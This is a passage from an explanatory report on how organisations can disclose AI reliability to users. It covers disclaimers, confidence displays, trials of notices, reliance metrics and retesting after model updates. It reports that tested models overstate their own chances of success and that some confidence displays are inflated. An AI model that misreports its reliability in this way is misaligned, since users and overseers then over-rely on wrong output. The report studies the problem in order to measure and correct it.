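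### Telling people beside the answer

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three ways of changing the answer itself. Each of 400 people recruited online tried two reasoning questions from the LSAT, an entrance test for American law schools, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jelly beans in two jars. They answered each question alone, read advice from GPT-4o and then answered again. The researchers chose the advice so that half the suggestions on the LSAT questions were wrong.

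A control group saw ordinary advice. A second group saw the same advice followed by a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information". A third saw coloured highlighting on words the model was uncertain about. Red marked words the model had given a probability below about 37%, and pink marked those below about 61%. The fourth group saw advice that gave the reasoning but left participants to work out the answer.

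The table covers the LSAT questions on which a participant's first answer differed from the advice. The ratio is the share of right advice that people followed divided by the share of wrong advice they followed. A ratio of 1 means they followed both at the same rate.

| Form of the advice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice rejected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 66% | 44% | 1.17 |
| with disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 1.62 |
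| with highlighting | 52% | 62% | 1.35 |
| without the answer | 58% | 63% | 1.54 |

Leaving out the answer and highlighting each significantly increased the rejection of wrong advice, but people also appeared to follow less of the right advice. Only the one-sentence disclaimer significantly improved the ratio, and none of the three methods improved it with the jars. With 12 comparisons of ratios against the control group, one result this strong could easily be chance. The groups' final scores did not differ significantly on either task.

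The effect of highlighting also depends on how often the advice is wrong. Half of the advice on the LSAT questions was wrong, whereas a useful system is right much more often. If people behaved as in the table with a system that was right 90% of the time, they would make the appropriate choice in 64% of cases with ordinary advice and only 53% with highlighting. The drop in how often people followed right advice was not statistically significant, so highlighting may do less harm than these figures suggest. Still, a method that makes people reject more advice, both right and wrong, looks better in an experiment where errors are common than it would in an office where they are rare.

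The jars allowed a finer measure, because people can move part of the way towards a suggested number. Researchers calculate the weight of advice as

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who guesses 400, reads a suggestion of 600 and settles on 500 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. If any weight above zero counts as reliance, the control group relied on 91% of the suggestions that would have improved their estimates and rejected 15% of those that would not. People who had to calculate the suggested number themselves relied on 67% of the helpful suggestions and rejected 43% of the unhelpful ones. They also spent much longer on the advice. Some evidently decided the number was not worth calculating, which reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance.

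Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether their decisions were right. On the LSAT questions, it rose more after wrong decisions about the advice than after right ones. This makes it less worrying that the risk cards of Zhou, Tu and colleagues failed to raise people's confidence, since a user who is unsure when to rely on a system may be better off than one who is wrongly certain.

Other studies have found little benefit from general warnings. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed experiments on whether people notice false information from AI, and general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one trial, the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how often medical students took its diagnostic advice.

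The review separates three steps that a warning could affect: suspecting that an answer is wrong, checking it, and deciding whether to use it. A general warning is meant to raise suspicion, but suspicion helps little if checking is too slow or the user does not know where to look. Source citations appear to work better because they make checking easier. Explanations without sources can increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. Blanchard and colleagues also see promise in describing where a system fails, though they base this partly on experiments by Cabrera and colleagues that had modest results.

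In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a case discussed in the review, a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. The case shows why it matters where and when users see information. A system card is also separate from the chat window where a user reads an answer. By contrast, Fable 5 users see a notice when another model takes over, which is when the card's figures stop applying.

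Even well-placed messages can lose their effect. Bo, Wan and Anderson warn that users may learn to ignore a disclaimer that never changes, and their participants saw it on only four questions. A message that appears only for a risky kind of task should stay effective longer, because users can tell from its appearance that the task is risky. The clerk's office could show its refund entry on refund letters and nothing on sorted complaints.

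### Showing the system's confidence

A task-level message is the same for every refund, while a confidence display varies from one answer to the next. The display is usually a percentage or a phrase such as "I'm fairly sure". In principle it can separate good outputs from bad ones within a single kind of task, which a capability profile cannot do.

Suppose the clerk's system marks 50 of 100 refunds "high confidence" and gets 40 of those right, but only 10 of the other 50. A clerk who accepts the first group and works out the second by hand, at the usual 70% success rate, gets 40 + 35 = 75 refunds right, compared with 70 for the clerk alone and 50 for the system alone. Now suppose the system is overconfident and marks 80 refunds "high confidence", of which 45 are right. With the same policy, the clerk gets 45 + 14 = 59 refunds right, fewer than the 70 they would get right without the system.

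*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) measured how people respond when an AI's stated confidence is inaccurate. Participants saw photographs of cities and chose from three options where each was taken. An AI then suggested an answer with a confidence percentage, and they made a final choice. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average displayed confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. The table gives the results for the first 126 participants.

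| Average confidence shown | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy from using the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (accurate) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points |

An average error of ten points in confidence, in either direction, removed about 40% of the benefit. People accepted more wrong advice when confidence was too high and rejected more right advice when it was too low. Only about a quarter of the people in the two groups with inaccurate confidence recognised the problem.

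In a second experiment with another 126 people, the researchers told participants whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or accurate in its confidence. They also gave feedback after each practice task and a summary of the AI's performance. About three-quarters of the people shown inaccurate confidence levels now recognised the fault. They accepted wrong advice from the overconfident AI less often, but they lost trust in its predictions and rejected correct advice more often. Their final results did not improve significantly.

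A developer who knows that a display is inaccurate should therefore correct the numbers instead of adding a warning about them. If answers marked 80% are right 70% of the time, the display can show 70%. The participants in the second experiment had to make this correction in their heads, and many evidently discounted the system as a whole. Correcting the numbers makes them accurate on average, but it does not improve the system's ability to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

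A few confident mistakes can do lasting damage to users' trust. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), people bet up to 10 cents on whether each of 60 answers was right. The questions had made-up premises, so participants had to rely on the displayed confidence. One group saw ten ordinary answers, then five wrong answers with high confidence, then 45 ordinary ones. Its bets averaged 5 cents, compared with 7 cents in a group that saw no such mistakes. It also earned 4.0 cents per answer afterwards, compared with 5.2 in the other group.

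Correct answers shown with low confidence did less harm to trust, but they reduced earnings almost as much, to 4.2 cents. In further tests, one high-confidence error had no significant effect on bets, but three did. Dhuliawala and colleagues simulated the AI and chose its confidence levels, so the exact numbers will not apply to a real product. The pattern is still a reason to treat high-confidence errors as the most serious fault in a display.

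Accurate confidence displays do not always improve decisions, because people who doubt an answer may be unable to find a better one, as in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues. These displays therefore suit professionals who can handle doubtful cases themselves. Lay users also need to know whom to ask when the system's confidence is low.

### Whether a model can predict its own success

For a long job, users would rather know the chance of failure before the system starts. The programmer described earlier, who spends 20 minutes instructing the system and checking its work, saves time by handing over a 40-minute task only if the success rate is above 50%. If the model predicts an 80% chance of success but succeeds only 40% of the time, the programmer who hands over the task would spend 44 minutes on average instead of 40.

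Evidence from 2025 suggests that such mistakes are common. Barkan and colleagues found that every model they tested was overconfident about its own chances of success, though most did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would complete. On tasks with several steps, several leading models became more overconfident as they went along. After seeing records of their own failures, some models lowered their estimates and made better choices about which tasks to take on, but others did not learn from them.

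Overconfidence alone is fairly easy to handle if it is stable. An integrator can record predictions and results, find that tasks given a 90% chance of success succeed about 60% of the time in its office, and set its rules accordingly. If the gap changes during a job or with a new version, the record soon becomes unreliable. A system that is poor at separating likely successes from likely failures is harder to fix, because adjusting its numbers will not put the tasks in the right order.

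A model's confidence in a single factual answer is likewise better than guessing but leaves many errors. Predicting success on a long job is a different problem because the model has to anticipate obstacles it has not yet met. Barkan and colleagues also tested models older than the leading systems of late 2026, so their figures don't establish how well current models predict their own success.

Instead of asking the model to forecast its own success, an integrator can use the measured success rate on similar past tasks, which a capability profile contains. Another option is a separate predictor, such as the general-scales method, which still needs to be tested on office work. Until a model's own forecasts pass a test on the integrator's tasks, the measured rate is the safer figure to show users.

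### The options compared

An organisation can combine several of these methods because they serve different people at different moments. The table lists each method's effects in experiments, or its expected effects where no experiment exists.

| Option | What it changes | Cost | Whom it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| General disclaimer on every screen or reply | Little in most tests; better reliance on one of two tasks in the trial by Bo, Wan and Anderson | Almost no reading time, but users may stop noticing it | New or occasional users, as a supplement |
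| Risk cards before use | Lower trust, but no more confidence in deciding when to rely; effect on reliance unknown | Reading time, and doubt without a clear next step | People who know little about AI, if the cards also say what to do |
| Accuracy label on each system | Fewer bad systems chosen in every market tested, but no clear gain in right decisions where nine in ten systems were bad (Erlei and colleagues) | Hides systems that do well in tests and badly in use | Buyers choosing between products |
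| Short card | Better and quicker written recommendations than a long report (Bogucka and colleagues) | Leaves out details that some decisions need | Managers deciding whether to adopt a system |
| Long report | Lets experts check the evidence and warn others | Hours of reading | Safety researchers, regulators and specialist reviewers |
| Task-specific entry beside the output | Should direct checking to likely errors; not tested in this exact form | The software must recognise the task, and someone must measure the success rate | Staff who use a system for a few regular jobs |
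| Confidence beside each answer | More benefit from the system if accurate, and much less if not (Li and colleagues) | Continual testing and correction of the numbers | Professionals who can handle doubtful cases themselves |
| Highlighted uncertain words | Less wrong advice accepted on reasoning questions, but no clear gain in appropriate reliance | More time, and a lower opinion of the system's accuracy and usefulness | Perhaps trained users; no clear case for the public |
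| Reasoning without the answer | Less over-reliance, sometimes with more under-reliance | Much more time per question | Students, for whom doing the last step is part of the purpose |

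## Testing whether a disclosure works and keeping it accurate

The published experiments don't show whether an entry like the one on refunds would change what clerks do, so an office that writes one has to test it on its own staff, and again when the system changes.

### Setting up the trial

The trial should compare the new notice with the one people see now. Most offices already show some notice, even if it is only the supplier's warning that the system can make mistakes, and they need to know whether replacing it is worth the trouble. The office should assign people to the two notices at random. If one team volunteers for the new notice, any difference in results could come from that team's skill rather than from the notice.

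The office can reuse the outputs it scored for the capability profile as test cases, because it already knows which are wrong. Everyone should see the same outputs, and the share that are wrong should match the share in normal work. Participants also need a stake in deciding correctly. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes an imaginary trial in which 200 people earn $0.50 for each correct final decision. They predict whether each of 20 defendants will be re-arrested, first alone and then with an AI's recommendation. Half see one kind of explanation and half another.

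Asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice shows what they would have done without it, but can also change their behaviour. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on re-arrest and found that people who answered first followed the AI at a rate closer to the ideal than people who saw its recommendation immediately. If staff don't normally answer first, a separate group can do the cases without the AI instead.

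For each notice, the office then counts how many correct and how many incorrect outputs people accepted. It should also record people's final decisions and how long they took.

### Why ratings are not enough

It would be much easier to ask people whether they trust the system or like the notice. Wischnewski and colleagues found three ways of measuring calibration in the 96 papers they reviewed. In the most common one, researchers used such ratings to check whether people trusted a reliable system more than an unreliable one. Suppose people rate their trust at 6 out of 7 for a system that is right 95% of the time and 5 out of 7 for one that is right 55% of the time. They have ranked the two correctly, but they may still trust the second far too much.

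Other researchers calculated the correlation between trust and reliability. This is better, but someone whose trust changes too much whenever reliability changes would also show a strong correlation. The third method, which only 18 papers used, compares people's behaviour with an ideal user's. In one, participants searched images for dangerous vehicles and could hand some to an automated aid. They earned credit for speed and accuracy, so the researchers could work out how many images it made sense to hand over. Behaviour needs interpreting too, since people may accept an output to save effort. Wischnewski and colleagues therefore recommend collecting both behavioural data and ratings.

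Users can be more satisfied with a system even when they perform worse with it. In one experiment that Blanchard and colleagues review, people choosing a car were more satisfied with a search tool built on a language model, even when they made less accurate decisions with it. In another, the explanations that increased reliance on wrong answers also made the answers seem better. Logging whether staff opened the order record would be more informative than asking them how careful they felt.

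### Three notices for one system

Suppose a travel insurer's system works out the payment on each claim and is right 80% of the time. Staff who reject its figure work out the payment themselves and are right 60% of the time, whether or not the system was right. The insurer compares its old notice with a blanket warning to check everything and with a notice that names the kinds of claims the system often gets wrong. The table covers 1,000 claims, of which the system gets 800 right and 200 wrong.

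| Step | Old notice | Blanket warning | Task-specific notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 90% of 800 = 720 | 75% of 800 = 600 | 88% of 800 = 704 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 60% of 200 = 120 | 45% of 200 = 90 | 35% of 200 = 70 |
| Outputs rejected | 80 + 80 = 160 | 200 + 110 = 310 | 96 + 130 = 226 |
| Rejected claims that staff get right | 60% of 160 = 96 | 60% of 310 = 186 | 60% of 226 = 135.6 |
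| Right payments in total | 720 + 96 = 816 | 600 + 186 = 786 | 704 + 135.6 = 839.6 |
| Final accuracy | 81.6% | 78.6% | 84.0% |

The blanket warning reduces over-reliance by a quarter, from 120 wrong outputs accepted to 90, but makes decisions worse overall. Staff reject 30 more wrong outputs and correct 18 of them. They also reject 120 more correct outputs and get 48 of those wrong, so 30 fewer payments are handled correctly. Accepting every output would have been more accurate, at 80%. With the task-specific notice, staff correct 30 more wrong outputs and introduce errors into only about six correct ones.

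If p is the system's success rate, q is the users' success rate when they reject its output, and a and w are the shares of right and wrong outputs they accept, then

final accuracy = q + p(1 − q)a − (1 − p)qw

With the insurer's figures, this is 0.6 + 0.32a − 0.12w. Lowering a by one percentage point reduces the result almost three times as much as lowering w by one point increases it. A warning that lowers a and w by the same amount helps only if p is less than q, meaning the system is worse than its users.

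A trial with too many wrong outputs would make the blanket warning look better than it is, as with the highlighting that Bo, Wan and Anderson tested. If half the outputs were wrong and people behaved the same way, the old notice would score 60.0% and the blanket warning 61.5%.

If working out a payment takes ten minutes, the blanket warning also adds 25 hours of work per 1,000 claims. The task-specific notice adds 11 hours, or about 28 minutes for each extra correct payment.

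A small trial can detect the change in over-reliance but not the change in final accuracy. With the usual settings (a 5% risk of finding a difference that isn't there and an 80% chance of finding one that is), about 300 claims per group are enough to distinguish accepting 60% of wrong outputs from accepting 35%. Distinguishing 81.6% from 84.0% accuracy takes about 4,000 per group. If the notice does not affect q, the insurer can put the measured a and w into the formula and needs only about 830 per group. These figures assume that claims are independent, but decisions by the same person tend to be alike, so a trial in which each person handles many claims needs more claims.

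### Separating two causes of poor decisions

The drawback of counting right and wrong outputs is that it means judging each decision by its result. If the system sorts 90% of items correctly and a clerk sorts 70% correctly, it is sensible for the clerk to accept the system's answer every time, but one acceptance in ten will count as a mistake.

Guo and colleagues point out that this can lead to contradictory conclusions. When people with an AI do worse than the AI alone, they seem to rely on it too little, because they would have done better by accepting all its advice. But when researchers look for the cause, they often find that most of the loss comes from people accepting wrong advice, which looks like relying on it too much.

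An alternative is to compare people with an ideal decision-maker who knows how likely the person and the system each are to be right, given the information available. This approach defines reliance as the share of disagreements in which someone follows the system instead of their own first answer.

Suppose the clerks and their system disagree on 100 complaints, 50 involving sorting decisions and 50 involving refund decisions. The system is right on 40 of the sorting decisions and 15 of the refund decisions, and the clerks are right on the rest. The clerks follow the system on 40 of the sorting decisions and 30 of the refund decisions, and within each type they cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The table gives the four scores used in the method.

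| Score | How to reach it | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | follow the system every time: 40 + 15 | 55 |
| Benchmark | follow the system on sorting and the clerks on refunds: 40 + 35 | 75 |
| Best score at the clerks' own rate of reliance (70%) | follow the system on all 50 sortings and 20 of the refunds: 40 + 6 + 21 | 67 |
| Actual score | 34 on sorting, 23 on refunds | 57 |

The clerks gained only two right answers over the baseline, out of a possible 20. Guo and colleagues divide the shortfall into two losses. Reliance loss comes from following the system too often or too rarely, and here it is (75 − 67)/20 = 40% of the possible gain. Discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong cases, and here it is (67 − 57)/20 = 50%.

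A general warning addresses only the first loss, and it can fail even when it achieves the ideal rate, which is following the system in 50 of the 100 disagreements. If a warning brought the clerks down from 70 to 50 by reducing both types in proportion, their score would fall from 57 to about 54. The warning would need to tell them that refunds are the problem.

Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment with questions from a law school entrance test. Nearly all the loss in people's scores came from following the AI on the wrong questions. The original researchers suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much, and people did follow it too often, but this lowered their scores very little. In an experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker gained little from their opinions.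 A team can check for this before a trial by comparing the baseline with the benchmark. If they are close, a notice can hardly raise people's scores above what the system or the staff, whichever is better, would achieve alone. It can still help people who score below that level, as participants in the hotel-review experiment generally did.

The benchmark is harder to calculate when every case is different. An ideal decision-maker fitted to the results of 100 unique letters would appear to know which answer was right each time, so the benchmark would be too high. Guo and colleagues also calculate a lower estimate by grouping similar cases, as this example does with sortings and refunds. Their method assumes a choice between two answers, so it does not suit a clerk who keeps the system's letter and corrects the amount.

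### When a better version makes decisions worse

A successful trial's result applies only to the version of the system tested. Suppose the clerks' supplier releases version 3, which gets 75% of sorting tasks and 90% of refunds right. Its overall score is 82.5%, up from 70%. Clerks who still follow the old profile use it for sorting and work out refunds by hand. They now get 75 + 70 = 145 of 200 tasks right, down from 160. With a new profile, they would use the system for both and get 165 right.

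*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested this effect with a game. Online workers decided whether each of 150 objects was defective. They could accept the recommendation of an AI called Marvin or give up the chance of a reward to get a perfect answer. Accepting right advice earned 4 cents and accepting wrong advice lost 16. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so always accepting earned nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0), the same as never accepting. Workers could make money only by learning where Marvin failed, for example on blue squares.

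Halfway through, some of the workers received an update that raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. When the update only removed errors, so that Marvin still failed on small blue squares but not on large ones, they earned more. When it introduced errors on objects Marvin had previously judged correctly, they earned less than workers who got no update, because they had to learn Marvin's weaknesses again.

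Bansal and colleagues measure the compatibility of an update as

compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version gets right

Researchers trained simple classifiers on 200 examples, then trained new ones on 5,000. Performance improved in every test, but compatibility ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. At 0.40, the new classifier fails on 60% of the cases that the old one got right. Developers can reduce these new errors by penalising them in training, and the first gains in compatibility reduce accuracy only slightly.

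These classifiers were much simpler than a language model, but updating a language model also turns some of its right answers wrong, which researchers call negative flips. *MUSCLE* (2024) found negative flip rates of more than 60% in some updates, and more flips when the overall improvement was small. Summaries produced many flips partly because their scores react to small changes in wording. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for signals that predict which answers will flip and found none that worked in every case, so testing the new version is still necessary.

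Users don't adjust accurately to changes in a system's reliability on their own. In a study that Wischnewski and colleagues describe, people reacted slowly to such changes. They rated a system that had fallen from perfect to 80% as less reliable than one that had been at 80% all along, and they underrated improving systems. Clerks may therefore need to hear about improvements as much as about new faults.

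The best time to tell users about a change is probably when it happens. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) followed 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The way they phrased requests had settled with the old model, but with the new one it again varied about as much as a beginner's. These people knew the model was different because they had chosen to switch, but users often don't know. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a paper on mental-health uses of chatbots, notes that users typically have no record of what an update changed and no way to decline it.

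### What to retest

A product can get worse even if the model stays the same. In early 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained that it had got worse. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort on 4 March to reduce delays and introduced a fault in how the tool stored data on 26 March. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to make answers shorter. The instruction made the code worse, and the company removed it four days later. Integrators who used the same models through the API were not affected.

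Anthropic's tests did not reproduce the problems at first. InfoQ (2026) reports that the tests were too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality, and that staff were using different builds than the public was. Anthropic has promised to test each model more broadly whenever it changes the tool's standing instructions, and to make its releases more gradual.

An office would also struggle to notice such a drop. Detecting a fall from 90% to 87% takes about 1,800 cases per version if each version gets a fresh sample. Running the same cases through both versions takes fewer, about 600 if 5% of answers change from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right. The office can also read the newly wrong answers to see whether they have something in common.

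| What changes | What to retest |
|---|---|
| Model | Every task type, including those that went well before, with a count of newly wrong answers |
| Harness, such as instructions, tools or reasoning effort | Every task type that uses the changed part, and all of them if the instructions or effort change |
| Safeguards | The share of ordinary cases that the system now refuses or answers only in part, and the success rate on the rest |
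| Routing of some requests to another model | The share of cases that each model handles, and each model's success rate |

If only a success rate changes, the office can correct the figure. But if the typical error changes, the office also has to rewrite the instruction in the notice and test the new wording.

Each entry in the profile should have a date and a version number. The refund entry might end: "Entry 5, tested 3 August 2026 on complaints from May to July. Covers version 2 with the price list, at default effort. Expires on 3 November or when the system changes." The expiry date matters because a supplier may change something without announcing it, and customers' complaints change too. When an entry expires, the office should replace its figures with "not yet tested on this version". It should archive old entries with a line on what changed, so that a manager investigating a wrong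 refund from July can see what the clerks knew at the time.

### Signs that a notice is failing

The clearest sign that a disclosure isn't working is that it reduces reliance on correct and incorrect outputs equally, as the insurer's blanket warning did. It has made people more suspicious without helping them decide which outputs to rely on. A stronger warning will not fix this, but a more specific description of the task or the error may.

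The effect of a disclosure can also fade. Suppose that, three months after the insurer adopts the task-specific notice, staff still accept 88% of right outputs but now accept 55% of wrong ones, up from 35%. Final accuracy has fallen back to 81.6%, the same as with the old notice. To detect this, the insurer can mix already scored claims into the normal queue, tell staff it is doing so, and block payment on those claims. It should also check the system's success rate at the same time, because staff who disregard the notice may have noticed that the system has improved.

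Sometimes users cannot say which tasks the notice covers. A manager can test this by showing them ten claims and asking which ones the notice applies to and what they would check. If they answer "everything" or "anything important", they have read the task-specific notice as a general warning. If they pick the right claims and name the right check but still accept wrong payments, they understand the notice but probably lack the time or skill to act on it, so rewording it will not help.
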